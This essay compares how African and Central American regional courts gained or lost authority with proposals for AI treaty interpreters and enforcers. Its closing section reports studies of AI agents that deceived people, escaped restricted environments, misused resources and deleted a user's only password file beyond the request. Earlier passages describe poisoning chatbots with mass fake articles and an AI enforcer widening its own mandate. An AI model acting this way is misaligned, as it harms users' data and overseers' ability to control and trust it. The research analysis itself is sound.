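Mugabe called the judgment "absolute nonsense". Zimbabwe's High Court refused to enforce it because parliament had not ratified the Tribunal's protocol, according to ESCR-Net's *Mike Campbell and Others v. Republic of Zimbabwe*. The Tribunal repeatedly reported the disobedience to the SADC summit of heads of state, which imposed no sanctions. The judges had little reason to expect sanctions, because the summit had not punished Mugabe for breaking a power-sharing deal that SADC had brokered. One former judge told Alter, Gathii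 and Helfer that the applicant had a remedy and "it needed to be enforced".

In August 2010 the summit ordered a review of the Tribunal and did not renew the terms of five judges. The four who remained were too few to accept new cases. Zimbabwe announced that the summit had suspended the Tribunal, but SADC's executive secretary denied this. The reviewer, a Cambridge law professor, concluded that the Tribunal was lawfully constituted and could hear human rights complaints. The region's justice ministers then proposed compromises that would have let private parties keep bringing cases, but Mugabe blocked them.

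In August 2014 the summit adopted a new protocol confining the Tribunal to disputes between states and, according to *The Role of the SADC Tribunal in Promoting Human Right*, ending its jurisdiction over human rights. The Tribunal was still closed in November 2025, according to *SADC Tribunal Still Closed — and Justice Still Denied* (2025), by Campbell's son-in-law, Freeth. The farmers had some success in South Africa, where Zimbabwe paid 20,000 dollars to stop the courts from seizing a property it owned.

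### East Africa: a weakened court that Kenya obeyed

The East African Community had three members in 2006: Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Its treaty requires an election for each country's seats in the regional assembly, but Kenya's government instead divided its seats among the parties in parliament. Opposition politicians sued in the East African Court of Justice. On 27 November 2006, in *Nyong'o v Attorney General of Kenya*, the court called this a "fictitious election" and barred Kenya's nominees from taking their seats until it decided the case.

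Kenya first proposed abolishing the Court, but Uganda and Tanzania refused. It then accused the two Kenyan judges of corruption to have them removed from the case. That also failed, and the government had to apologise to one of them, whom it had praised when he left his post in Kenya. Kenya next sought amendments to the treaty, which the three presidents approved on 14 December, seventeen days after the ruling. The amendments created an appeal division, added grounds for removing judges and gave private parties only two months to bring a complaint.

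The Court still confirmed its order against Kenya's nominees in March 2007. The other two governments stood by the order, and in May Kenya held new elections under rules that followed the Court's reading of the treaty. In 2008 the judges held that the three governments had broken the treaty by amending it without public consultation, but they left the amendments in force. An Indian court might have annulled them.

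The Court took its boldest step after this conflict. The treaty provides that the Court will receive jurisdiction over human rights through a later protocol, which the governments had not adopted. *Katabazi* (November 2007) concerned Ugandan treason suspects whom security forces had seized again after a court granted them bail. The judges said they would not "abdicate" their jurisdiction merely because the complaint involved human rights, and they relied on the treaty's commitment to the rule of law.

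*Katabazi* is a clearer case of mandate expansion than *Campbell*, because the East African treaty expressly left the decision on human rights jurisdiction to governments. Governments continued to dispute the Court's jurisdiction over human rights cases, but they did not close the Court, and these cases came to dominate its docket. Alter, Helfer and Madsen write that lawyers and campaign groups are beginning to accept the Court's authority on human rights, but that the officials who would have to change their conduct do not yet accept it.

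### West Africa: a court that Gambia could neither restrict nor obey

A 2005 protocol explicitly gave the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) power over human rights cases, and let people sue without first going to their national courts. In June 2008 the ECOWAS Court ordered Gambia to release a detained journalist, Ebrima Manneh, and pay him $100,000. A year later it agreed to hear the case of a second journalist, Musa Saidykhan, who said that Gambian agents had tortured him.

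In September 2009 Gambia proposed requiring complainants to exhaust national remedies, file within twelve months and rely only on treaties the accused state had ratified. Gambia had not ratified the United Nations convention against torture. Human rights groups publicised the proposals' link to Saidykhan's case and asked the ECOWAS Court for an emergency order. A committee of legal experts recommended rejecting the proposals, and the region's justice ministers accepted that recommendation in October.

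The ECOWAS Court kept all its powers, but Gambia was still ignoring its judgments in both journalists' cases when Alter, Gathii and Helfer wrote in 2016. The Court therefore lacked even narrow authority in those cases, despite having the clearest mandate of the three courts.

### Why the outcomes differed

Alter, Gathii and Helfer drew on more than fifty interviews to compare the three conflicts.

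| | West Africa | East Africa | Southern Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting government | Gambia, small and isolated | Kenya, the strongest power in its region | Zimbabwe, poor but with a revered leader |
| Regional secretariat | Informed judges and campaign groups | Let Kenya rush the changes through | Increasingly sided with Zimbabwe |
| If a judge's term ends with no successor | The judge stays | Governments decide | The protocol has no rule |
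| Effect on the court | None | New limits | Loss of judges, then of private access |
| Did the government comply? | No | Yes | No, apart from one payment |

"Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa" attributes the courts' different fates mainly to secretariats and civil society. All three regional organisations take decisions by consensus, which normally makes it hard to punish a court, so a government that wants to do so has to get around the usual procedures. When officials follow those procedures, the court's supporters have time to organise. In West Africa, officials gave notice of the important meetings. The East African Law Society was well funded and had its office in the same city as the court, but the secretariat did not consult it and Kenya moved too fast for it to organise. The Southern African lawyers' association depended on dues that national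 associations often paid late, and the region's secretariat, tribunal and most campaign groups were in three different countries.

This account is plausible, but three cases are too few to rule out other explanations. One is that Gambia was more isolated than Zimbabwe. Gambia was weak and its conduct was indefensible, while many of Zimbabwe's neighbours had land disputes of their own and sympathised with Mugabe. Alter, Gathii and Helfer reply that Gambia's proposals were modest, and that Nigeria, the region's strongest power, faced many pending cases and could have welcomed the proposals. Their reply weakens this explanation but does not refute it. The secretariats may also have been responding partly to what governments wanted. In Southern Africa, officials became less helpful to the Tribunal as Mugabe's campaign gained strength.

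Whether judges can stay in office after their terms expire probably deserves more weight than Alter, Gathii and Helfer give it. They consider appointment procedures unhelpful for explaining the outcomes, yet in their account Mugabe won largely by blocking reappointments. The consensus requirement protected the Tribunal's mandate from amendment, but it also let one government keep the Tribunal's seats empty, as the United States later did at the WTO. West African governments also once delayed appointments for several years, but the judges stayed in office and kept hearing cases. Letting judges stay on in Southern Africa would have denied Mugabe his easiest method, though he might have found another.

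### The African Court: access that governments can withdraw

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which began work in 2006, hears complaints against members of the African Union. Under Article 34(6) of its protocol, individuals and campaign groups can sue a state directly only if that state has made a separate declaration accepting such cases. According to Amnesty International's *Africa* (2026), 34 of the Union's 55 members have ratified the protocol. About a dozen states have made the declaration, but five have withdrawn it, leaving seven in July 2026.

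Rwanda withdrew first, in 2016, while an opposition politician, Victoire Ingabire Umuhoza, had a case against it. The Court accepted that Rwanda could withdraw but held that the withdrawal would take effect only after a year and would not stop pending cases. RFK Human Rights' *Tunisia Fact Sheet* (2025) points out that the protocol contains no such notice period. The Inter-American Court had gone further by refusing to let Peru leave its jurisdiction without leaving the whole Convention.

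In 2019 Tanzania, which hosts the Court, withdrew its declaration allowing direct complaints. Benin and Côte d'Ivoire followed in 2020, around the time the Court issued orders against excluding opposition candidates from elections. Benin said it had given notice before the Court ruled, according to Legalbrief's *Benin and Ivory Coast withdraw AfCHPR declarations*. Africa Briefing reported that Côte d'Ivoire complained of "serious and intolerable actions" by the Court. Tunisia gave notice in March 2025, but direct complaints would remain possible until March 2026 (Human Rights Watch 2025).

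Tardzenyuy (2026), in *The folly of asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power*, argues that these withdrawals were rational, because governments had kept the power to decide whether anyone could hold them to account. Europe's human rights system also began with optional access but later made it automatic, a protection the African Court lacks. But automatic access might have discouraged states from ratifying, and 21 members of the African Union have not ratified even the optional version.

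The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights can also refer cases to the Court, but it has done so only three times in twenty years. Amnesty International criticises the Union's political bodies for doing too little to make states carry out judgments. The Court has still decided more than 250 cases, so a court can issue many judgments even as access to it shrinks.

### Nicaragua in 2005: an order that nobody carried out

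The Central American Court of Justice has the unusual power, under its statute, to settle conflicts between the branches of a member state's government. In early 2005 Nicaragua's National Assembly amended the constitution to take control of senior appointments from President Enrique Bolaños. He turned to the court, which declared in March that the amendments could not be applied.

The Assembly ignored the ruling, and Nicaragua's Supreme Court denied that a regional court could decide such a question. The Liberal and Sandinista parties, which opposed Bolaños, dominated both institutions. The crisis ended in October with a political deal that postponed the amendments until the next president took office.

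The regional court had express jurisdiction and a sitting president's support, but no institution that could stop the amendments supported it.

### Famous courts and forgotten ones

Conclusions about how courts gain power depend on which courts researchers study. Suppose twenty courts make bold rulings and four of them win wide authority. Someone who studies only those four may conclude that bold rulings bring authority, although the other sixteen courts made them and did not gain it. Scholars risk this mistake with the European Court of Justice because it is both the boldest international court and the one they have studied most.

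Alter, Helfer and Madsen's project is skewed toward active courts. It covers ten of the most active among nearly two dozen, including the East African Court but not the Southern African Tribunal or the Central American Court. Alter, Gathii and Helfer's sample is skewed toward courts that faced retaliation, because they chose three that governments had seriously tried to punish. Their cases show what can happen after such an attempt, but not how often bold rulings provoke one. They note that most supposed attacks on international courts never go beyond criticism, and that when states revise a court's founding treaty, they usually widen its jurisdiction or access to it.

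Hardly anyone asked the East African Court to rule on trade, so no government had to attack it over such rulings. East African businesses told the legal scholar James Gathii that governments often broke the region's trade rules, but the businesses preferred to settle such problems through political contacts or other channels.

Comparing one court across countries or subjects avoids part of this bias, because the judges and their doctrines stay the same. Alter, Helfer and Madsen rate the Inter-American Court as having extensive authority in Colombia but little or none in Venezuela. They rate the International Court of Justice as having narrow authority over states with Islamic legal systems in territorial disputes, but none in disputes about diplomatic immunity. These comparisons still leave out courts that almost nobody uses, because those courts have too few cases to study.

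## AI systems as interpreters of agreements: proposals and tests

The courts described so far had human judges, and most of them needed other people to carry out their rulings. An AI system could interpret an agreement in four roles, which differ mainly in who has to act on its reading.

| Role | What the AI system does with its reading | Who has to act on it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
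| Self-limiting agent | Refuses instructions that would break the agreement | Only the agent | Proposal |
| Adviser | Gives it to a judge, an official or a party | Whoever asked | In use |
| Arbitrator | Writes it into an award | The parties, or a court that enforces the award | Available for some construction disputes, with a human who signs |
| Enforcer | Uses force or other sanctions against the party in breach | Only the enforcer | Proposal |

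Some judges already use AI as an adviser. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) describes an American case in which the majority and the dissent cited competing answers from ChatGPT on whether everyone knows that a hot car is dangerous.

### An arbitrator with a human signature

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, according to AAA-ICDR (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first award-generating tool from a major arbitration institution. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, and its use is voluntary.

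*AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) explains that the AAA's system summarises the case and drafts an award. The parties check that it has understood their submissions. According to the AAA, a human arbitrator then reviews the reasoning, revises the draft where necessary and signs it. The system had not issued an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), although the AAA planned to extend it to other disputes later that year.

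The signature protects the parties only if the arbitrator reviews the draft. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. In the United States, a party alleged that an arbitrator had let ChatGPT write parts of an award, but in December 2025 a federal court dismissed the case on jurisdictional grounds without considering the allegation.

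### Agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal from the Institute for Law and AI, concerns AI agents that governments would use for military, economic or intelligence work. Each agent would carry out its government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. Rival governments would worry less about what orders officials give, but they would still have to verify that each other's agents follow the treaty, which the article describes as a difficult problem in itself.

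Suppose such an agent manages fishing for one of the two states that share the lake, and a minister tells it to order the forty-metre platform with automatic nets. The agent must decide whether the platform is a boat. Under the Vienna Convention it would weigh the same evidence as the joint commission, such as how both states have treated moored barges. It would also have to consider other relevant international law, which could make its search almost endless. The article suggests that an agent could consult one body of law at a time and stop when it finds guidance.

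The Vienna Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, but it does require interpretation in good faith, which an AI system may be incapable of. The article argues that this might make the Convention's rules harder for an AI system to apply but would not disqualify it as an interpreter.

If the agent concludes that the platform is a boat, it refuses the order, but the other state and the joint commission can still read the clause differently. The article calls the agent's readings an internal compliance mechanism. AI systems have no legal personality under international law, so their interpretations do not bind others or automatically count as their government's. A human tribunal could still rule authoritatively.

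An agent that relies on state practice also depends on records that somebody may falsify. Many invented news reports might lead the lake agent to conclude that both states had always exempted moored craft. The article cites the legal scholars Deeks and Hollis, who worry that a language model's account of the law may depend more on the volume of text than on its source. It also cites studies of the Pravda network, a group of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time. That campaign was political, but the same method could work with false reports of how states apply a treaty.

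Governments could protect their agents from forgeries by letting them use only authenticated records, but whoever kept those records would then have some influence over what the treaty means. The article also suggests using the agents' own decisions as evidence of practice. Each agent might make hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year, enough that they could outweigh forgeries. However, interpretations that aren't binding on their own would then together help determine the treaty's meaning. The article acknowledges that governments might object to having their agents' interpretations treated as their own legal views.

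Even with reliable evidence, two agents may disagree because they work for different governments. The state that wants the platform can reasonably argue that the platform is not a boat, and a government lawyer would use that argument even though a neutral judge might reject it. According to the article, governments probably would not deploy agents that ignored national interests when choosing between defensible readings. Each state's agents would then follow a slightly different version of the treaty. The parties might tolerate small differences, but larger ones could be hard to detect, because an agent skilled at legal argument might justify a breach so well that human lawyers miss the flaw. Several agents working together might also break the treaty even though each considered its own step lawful.

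More detailed treaties would leave AI agents less to interpret. According to the article, agents can search very long documents, so negotiators could cover far more contingencies. OpenAI has taken the opposite approach with its Model Spec, which describes how its AI models should behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values and removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Relying on an AI system's judgment is riskier for the parties to a treaty, because they would need each other's consent to change the text if they disliked the results, whereas OpenAI can rewrite its document alone.

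### A judge restarted for every case

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) whether institutions run by human-level AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Computers can preserve a text almost perfectly, but the text will not settle every case. They therefore propose storing a mind that understands the text's purpose, such as an AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the institution's founders. When an unclear case arose, the institution would start a copy of the system in its original state, give it the relevant facts and ask for a judgment.

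Unlike a human judge, the copy would have no judicial career, no memory of earlier cases and no knowledge of the litigants. It would learn about past rulings only if somebody told it. Other AI systems would do the institution's daily work and ask the copy when they were unsure.

The authors favour this central interpretation for complex goals because they think it is easier to check whether a system intends to follow a known judge than whether it shares a complicated set of values. A single ruling also prevents different parts of the institution from acting on conflicting interpretations. But one faulty judge could mislead the whole institution, so they suggest using several judges and settling their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

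Restarting the judge does not remove all risk of drift, because a copy has to learn about a changed world before it can judge a case in it. What it learns might alter its values as well as its knowledge. The authors describe three signs of drift and a way to check for each:

- **Contradiction:** The informed copy wants something that plainly conflicts with clearly stated original values. Copies that know less about the case should be able to notice this.
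- **Rejection by a less-informed copy:** A short, accurate summary of the informed copy's view convinces a less-informed copy that it has abandoned a rule it never wanted broken. Less-informed copies therefore question the informed one, while other systems search for summaries that would make them object.
- **Dependence on irrelevant details:** The judgment changes with, for example, the order in which the copy hears the arguments. The institution therefore starts many copies, briefs them differently and compares their answers.

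A new judgment that shows none of these signs would presumably count as a proper response to new facts. If the copies could not agree, a cautious institution could choose a safe but imperfect option and keep its systems away from the argument that caused the disagreement. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical or technological progress so that fewer unforeseen cases arose.

Asking a less-informed copy of the AI about a judgment is a little like asking the agreement's founders. This test might have caught the European Court's doctrine of direct effect, because the drafters of the Treaty of Rome had deliberately kept private persons from suing governments in that court. But a less-informed copy could reject a good judgment without knowing the facts that justified it. Comparing many copies reveals random errors but not an error that all the copies share.

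The authors claim only that such an institution is feasible. They assume its builders can give AI systems the intended goals, and they warn that repeatedly resetting these systems could be wrong if the systems have moral status.

### Giving an AI enforcer weapons

*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay that describes itself as speculative, explains why rival powers might give an AI system control of their weapons. War is destructive, so there is almost always a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting, but they may fight anyway because neither can trust the other to keep its promises. In a Thucydides trap, a rising power cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, so the declining power may attack while it still can. An AI enforcer with weapons could punish whichever side broke the agreement. The essay suggests that it could also strongly guarantee that it would follow fixed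 rules indefinitely, which no human institution can do.

Leaders might not trust such a system with their security. The essay answers that AI would by then run much of their armies and economies, so the systems they already trusted would negotiate the deal and explain its advantages. AI systems might also verify each other's intentions better than people can, for example by inspecting each other's parameters or training a successor together. The guarantees would not have to be perfect, because the alternatives would be a preemptive war or falling hopelessly behind.

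The first agreement might cover very little, but the essay predicts that small deals would grow into comprehensive ones, perhaps quickly, because states that had found acceptable terms would rather settle the balance of power permanently than leave it open to challenge. The result would be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. According to the essay, a singleton could also arise without a deal if one power used AI to outgrow all the others.

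A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would behave like a large bureaucracy and try to expand its powers, since some might and others might not. But people under a bad singleton would have no other country to flee to, and no rival state could overtake it.

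As long as every state agreed to each new deal, the enforcer would be gaining powers that states had delegated to it, not expanding its own mandate. The history of international courts only partly supports the idea that such deals keep growing. European governments strengthened their court in the Maastricht Treaty, but Southern African governments took powers away from theirs. A state that expects to be much stronger in ten years also has a reason to prefer a temporary agreement now.

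One reader of the essay objected that as the stakes rise, states may find the risk of losing intolerable and go to war before they reach a deal, so the essay needs to show that AI improves coordination faster than it increases the danger. The essay accepts that rapid change makes commitments harder to trust, but argues that it also increases the pressure to negotiate. It gives no strong reason to think that this pressure would outweigh the loss of trust. The essay also warns that if the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could seize everything for themselves and make the arrangement permanent.

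The essay describes a hypothetical enforcer that follows "a specific set of rules" and does not discuss who would decide the cases those rules leave open. If the enforcer decided them itself, the states' safety would depend partly on how well it did so.

### Predicting a hidden clause

Gap-filling is hard to grade because usually nobody knows the right answer. Arbel and Hoffman solved this by withholding a clause of a real contract from readers and asking them to predict how it would settle a dispute. In a hypothetical dispute under one contract, between a talent agency and a rapper, the rapper cancelled a concert after a fall, and readers had to predict whether the agency still earned its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

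The researchers tested 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six AI models on three contracts. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Members of the public chose correctly 55 per cent of the time, lawyers and judges 59 per cent, and the AI models 88 per cent.

The models were less accurate about details. A second question tested the exact terms of each clause. The models answered both questions correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for people. In a contract for plastic bottles, 84 model runs correctly predicted that the buyer had to pay for surplus stock, but none identified the correct price. Almost all chose a price printed elsewhere in the contract.

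The models also relied heavily on what contracts usually contain. When they saw only a contract's title and the dispute, they chose correctly 68 per cent of the time. In a larger test with 119 contracts, they were right 94 per cent of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual rule, but only 60 per cent when it reversed that rule. A model classified the clauses as following or reversing the usual rule, so the difference is only suggestive. It matters for treaties between rival powers because these are rarer and less standardised than loan agreements.

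All six models failed on the same five contracts, and on two of these they all chose the same wrong answer. Shared errors like these are a problem for any scheme that relies on comparing many AI judges, including the restarted copies in *AGI and Lock-in*. Copies of one system would probably share more errors than models from different companies.

The experiment also tested only terms that the parties had agreed on. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that it provides little evidence about gaps where the parties disagreed or did not want a court to decide, which they suspect account for most live disputes. Treaties have many such gaps, including deliberately vague terms. Arbel and Hoffman therefore recommend using a model's prediction as evidence that both sides can challenge before a human judge. They also suggest that parties could name a model in their contract and run the draft through it before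 signing, to see how it would fill each gap. The parties would then leave fewer gaps by accident, though one might still stay silent about a prediction it disliked.

### Precedent, sympathy and wording

Another experiment compared an AI model with human judges. Earlier researchers had given American federal judges an appeal in an international war crimes case and varied the defendant's identity and the precedents. According to Arbel and Hoffman, the defendant's identity changed the share of judges who upheld the decision by 45 percentage points, although it was legally irrelevant. A weak precedent had no detectable effect. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and found that precedent strongly influenced the model but sympathy for the defendant did not.

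Parties that fear biased judges might welcome this result. But following precedent closely does not prevent a model from expanding its mandate, because it would also follow earlier rulings that read the mandate broadly.

An AI interpreter's answer can also depend on the wording of the question. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, about 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal questions. Arbel and Hoffman calculated from the published results how often the model's verdict changed. For two questions it changed in at most 3 per cent of the rewordings, and for a third in 2 to 9 per cent. For the other two, the estimates ranged from 28 to 52 per cent. All five questions came from hard appellate disputes, where an interpreter has the most discretion.

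Arbel and Hoffman reply that people disagree with each other about as much as the model's answers vary. But a party can privately try hundreds of wordings of a question on a model and submit only one that produces a favourable answer, which it cannot do with a human judge. Arbel and Hoffman would make parties disclose their wording so that opponents can test alternatives. In a newer test of 145 agreements, they asked each question twice, once asking whether one party should win and once whether the other should. The models gave consistent answers about 85 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the result changed with the party named in the question.

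## Would an AI enforcer accumulate authority in the same way?

The tests of AI interpreters mostly measured single answers, whereas courts gained authority through series of rulings that governments failed to reverse or escape. The argument that an AI enforcer would do the same has six premises, which the table compares with the record of human adjudicators.

| Premise | Where it held | Where it failed |
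|---|---|---|
| 1. Cases keep arising that the agreement leaves open | Every agreement described so far | None of them |
| 2. The enforcer decides those cases | The WTO, whose members never adopted an interpretation of their own | NAFTA, after the trade ministers' note |
| 3. Each reading supports the next | The European Court, from direct effect to supremacy | Investment tribunals that rejected each other's readings |
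| 4. The parties seldom reverse a reading | The WTO rulings on zeroing | The Barber protocol on pensions, in part |
| 5. Someone asks for broad readings, or the enforcer leans towards them | The European Court | The Andean Tribunal, outside intellectual property |
| 6. The parties can neither ignore the enforcer nor leave | India's Supreme Court, which governments largely obeyed | The Southern African Tribunal |

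If all six hold, the enforcer's mandate can grow without anyone having planned it. If one fails, the growth usually slows or stops.

### A cap on training runs

Suppose two rival powers, Eastland and Westland, sign a treaty to limit AI training runs. A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The treaty forbids both powers from permitting any run of more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The aim stated in its preamble is to prevent AI systems that could threaten either power's survival. An AI enforcer reads meters in both countries' data centres and can cut a centre's electricity when it finds a breach.

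Real drafts have equally broad aims. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose halting dangerous advances in AI. The preamble gives the agreement's primary purpose as reducing the risk of human extinction from artificial superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). An interpreter could use that purpose to justify a great many restrictions.

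Three years after Eastland and Westland sign their treaty, an Eastland company finds a way to train its model while people use it. Each conversation changes the parameters slightly, which takes $10^{17}$ operations. Ten million conversations a day use $10^{24}$ operations, so after a hundred days the company has used as many as the treaty allows for one training run.

**The first ruling.** Westland complains. The treaty does not say whether a "training run" is one continuous computation or all the updates to one model. The enforcer decides that updates to one model count together, because otherwise any company could avoid the cap by pausing training now and then. This is gap-filling, and whichever way the enforcer decided, it would still control only large-scale training.

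The enforcer makes its second ruling after companies in both countries start to save conversations and train on them later at other sites. The meters cannot distinguish this from the ordinary use of a finished model. The enforcer orders every large AI service to open its records, and says it will count all computation as training unless the operator proves otherwise. It reasons that it cannot verify the cap without these powers, much as the International Court of Justice reasoned about the United Nations in 1949.

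At this point, gap-filling becomes mandate expansion. Judge Hackworth's stricter test, which tied implied powers to express ones, might let the enforcer inspect a company it suspects of secret training. The test would hardly support a presumption against every operator, because that would put even companies that train nothing under the enforcer's control. The powers that made the agreement may also have deliberately left out such inspections, since *Treaty-Following AI* lists intrusive monitoring among the likely obstacles to agreements about advanced AI.

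**The third ruling.** A Westland laboratory finds a way to produce the same abilities with a tenth of the computation. It trains a model with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a fifth of the cap, and Eastland complains. The enforcer cites its first ruling for the principle that a run's effect matters more than its form, and uses the records that its second ruling opened. It finds a breach because training an equally capable model with the old method would have taken $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, twice the cap.

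The treaty's text plainly permits the run, though the third ruling looks like a modest step from the second. The cap on size has become a cap on ability, which neither power accepted. Banning the lake treaty's 11.9-metre boats would be the same kind of change.

### New gaps and the option of asking

Even if AI helped them cover more contingencies, negotiators could not write a rule for a training method that nobody had invented yet. AI also speeds up the research that produces such methods, so a treaty about AI would probably develop gaps faster than a treaty about tariffs.

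An AI enforcer that found a gap in the agreement could ask both governments how to fill it rather than decide alone. It could send the question within seconds of noticing the gap, explain what each answer would imply and wait for a reply. A court normally learns of a gap only when a dispute reaches it, often years after the conduct began.

However, the powers can be asked quickly and still take a long time to agree. Eastland gains from every day its company keeps training, so it has a reason not to answer. If the treaty allows disputed conduct until both powers reply, Eastland can get its way by staying silent. If the treaty forbids such conduct, Westland can stop any new Eastland technology by objecting. Ecuador had the same problem when it asked the United States to confirm a reading of their investment treaty and got no answer. Consultation therefore weakens the second premise only if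 the powers have agreed in advance on what happens when they disagree.

### Thousands of decisions a year

The powers could restart the enforcer for every case, like the stored judge in *AGI and Lock-in*. It would then have no career and no memory of its rulings. But governments and companies want similar cases decided the same way, so somebody would probably give each new copy the earlier decisions. A copy that had read the first two rulings on training could reach the third as easily as the copies that wrote those two.

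An AI enforcer would also accumulate precedents much faster. Alter and Helfer calculate that the European Court of Justice decided an average of about 86 cases a year between 1960 and 1985. In 2025 it completed 774 cases and had 1,322 pending at the end of the year, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. An AI enforcer that made a hundred decisions a day about data centres would make 36,500 a year, more than 400 times the court's early average.

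A simple model shows when this number matters. Let *N* be the number of decisions a year, *q* the share that the text leaves open, *b* the share of those that the enforcer decides broadly, and *d* the proportion by which one such decision widens or narrows the treaty's coverage. Then, for small changes,

$$\text{yearly growth in coverage} \approx N \times q \times (2b-1) \times d$$

If the enforcer decides half the open cases broadly and half narrowly, coverage does not grow, however many cases there are. But suppose the enforcer hears 36,500 cases a year, 1 per cent of them are open, and it decides 60 per cent of those broadly. If each decision expands or shrinks coverage by 0.1 per cent, coverage grows by about 7 per cent a year and doubles in roughly a decade. With 86 cases a year and the same percentages, it would grow by less than 0.02 per cent a year.

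The model is unfair to courts in one respect, because the disputes that reach judges are more often hard. The European Court also expanded its authority mainly through a few large steps, which governments could at least see. An AI enforcer could reach the same position through hundreds of small decisions, none important enough to make a minister object.

The same volume makes a tilt easier to measure. With 365 open cases a year, a 60 per cent rate of broad decisions is almost four standard errors above an even split, so it is very unlikely to be chance. A court that decided one open case a year would have produced too few decisions for anyone to detect such a tilt. The powers would still have to agree on which decisions were broad and on what rate an honest interpreter would produce, which need not be 50 per cent.

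### What two powers can undo

Eastland and Westland can overturn a ruling only if both agree. In the model of states on a line, a ruling stands only if it lies between what the two powers want. Adding states with a veto can widen that range but never narrow it. Alter and Helfer cite a similar prediction by the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg that judges make more law when a treaty has more parties and is harder to amend or leave. A treaty between two powers should therefore give its enforcer less protection from reversal than the European Court has.

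The training rulings show that it would still have some. Westland benefits from the first ruling and would veto its reversal. Eastland would do the same for the third. The second ruling burdens companies in both countries, so the powers might agree to cancel it, unless each fears what the other would hide once the inspections stopped.

They could also exchange the first ruling for the third. AI advisers might draft such a deal in hours, but the zeroing dispute suggests that the time it takes is not the main obstacle. Like the United States in that dispute, Eastland might refuse to make concessions for something it believed it already had. The United States waited for the terms of the WTO's judges to end, but neither power could do the same with the enforcer unless the treaty gave it a term.

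### Who would ask for broad readings

If the demand hypothesis also holds for AI enforcers, the growth of an enforcer's authority will depend on its users, here the two powers, their companies and the AI agents that work for them. Eastland leads in training during ordinary use and Westland leads in efficient methods, so each asks the enforcer to interpret the cap broadly enough to cover the field where the other leads. Together they obtain more restrictions than either wanted.

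This demand is less one-sided than in investment arbitration, where only investors bring claims. Any reading of the agreement that Westland wins also binds its own companies, so it has a reason to ask for less. That reason is weaker if the two powers' technologies differ so much that a ruling hurts mainly one of them.

AI agents could make litigation much cheaper. An agent could file a complaint about every suspicious meter reading and, if it had a copy of the enforcer, test its arguments on the copy first. Suppose one wording in 500 would persuade the enforcer to accept a broad but unsound interpretation. If the chances are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 wordings has an 86 per cent probability of finding at least one that works, by the same formula used for repeated investment claims.

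The powers could prevent these private rehearsals by keeping the enforcer's parameters secret. But they would then have to trust a system they could not inspect, and inspection is one of the main reasons to think rivals could trust an AI enforcer. They could instead let inspectors examine it under supervision, although an inspector who learned which arguments worked might pass them on.

An enforcer that can switch off a data centre also needs no compliance constituency. If Alter and Helfer are right that the lack of one restrained the Andean Tribunal, giving an enforcer direct control removes one of the limits on how far courts expanded their authority.

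### Overreach learned in training

An ambitious judge may issue broad rulings, and an AI system could do the same because of tendencies it acquired in training. It might pursue power for itself, or it might exceed its instructions to complete the task. The evidence from 2026 is much stronger for the second tendency.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, to finish the work or to appear to have finished it. Some broke out of the restricted environments they were supposed to work in, or used resources not meant for them. However, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

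Agents overstep on ordinary work too. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave programming agents harmless tasks and recorded what the agents did beyond the request. In one task, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a company's passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products they tested deleted the password file.

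The researchers ran about 7,500 trials across 500 such tasks, and two of their results bear on treaties. First, they compared prompts that were identical except for a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. In these paired tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped 17.1 per cent of the time without the passage and never with it. This suggests that clear written limits work well. But the difficult cases under a treaty are those where the text sets no clear limit, so an enforcer has to infer its authority, as the agents did without the passage.

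The second result is that product design affected how often agents overstepped. Agents in a product built to ask before continuing overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of trials, against 5.4 to 27.7 per cent in the three more permissive products. The rate for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent depending on the product it ran in. A tendency to exceed instructions therefore explains only part of the overstepping. The opportunity to act without asking matters at least as much, just as access rules and exposure to punishment matter in theories of courts.

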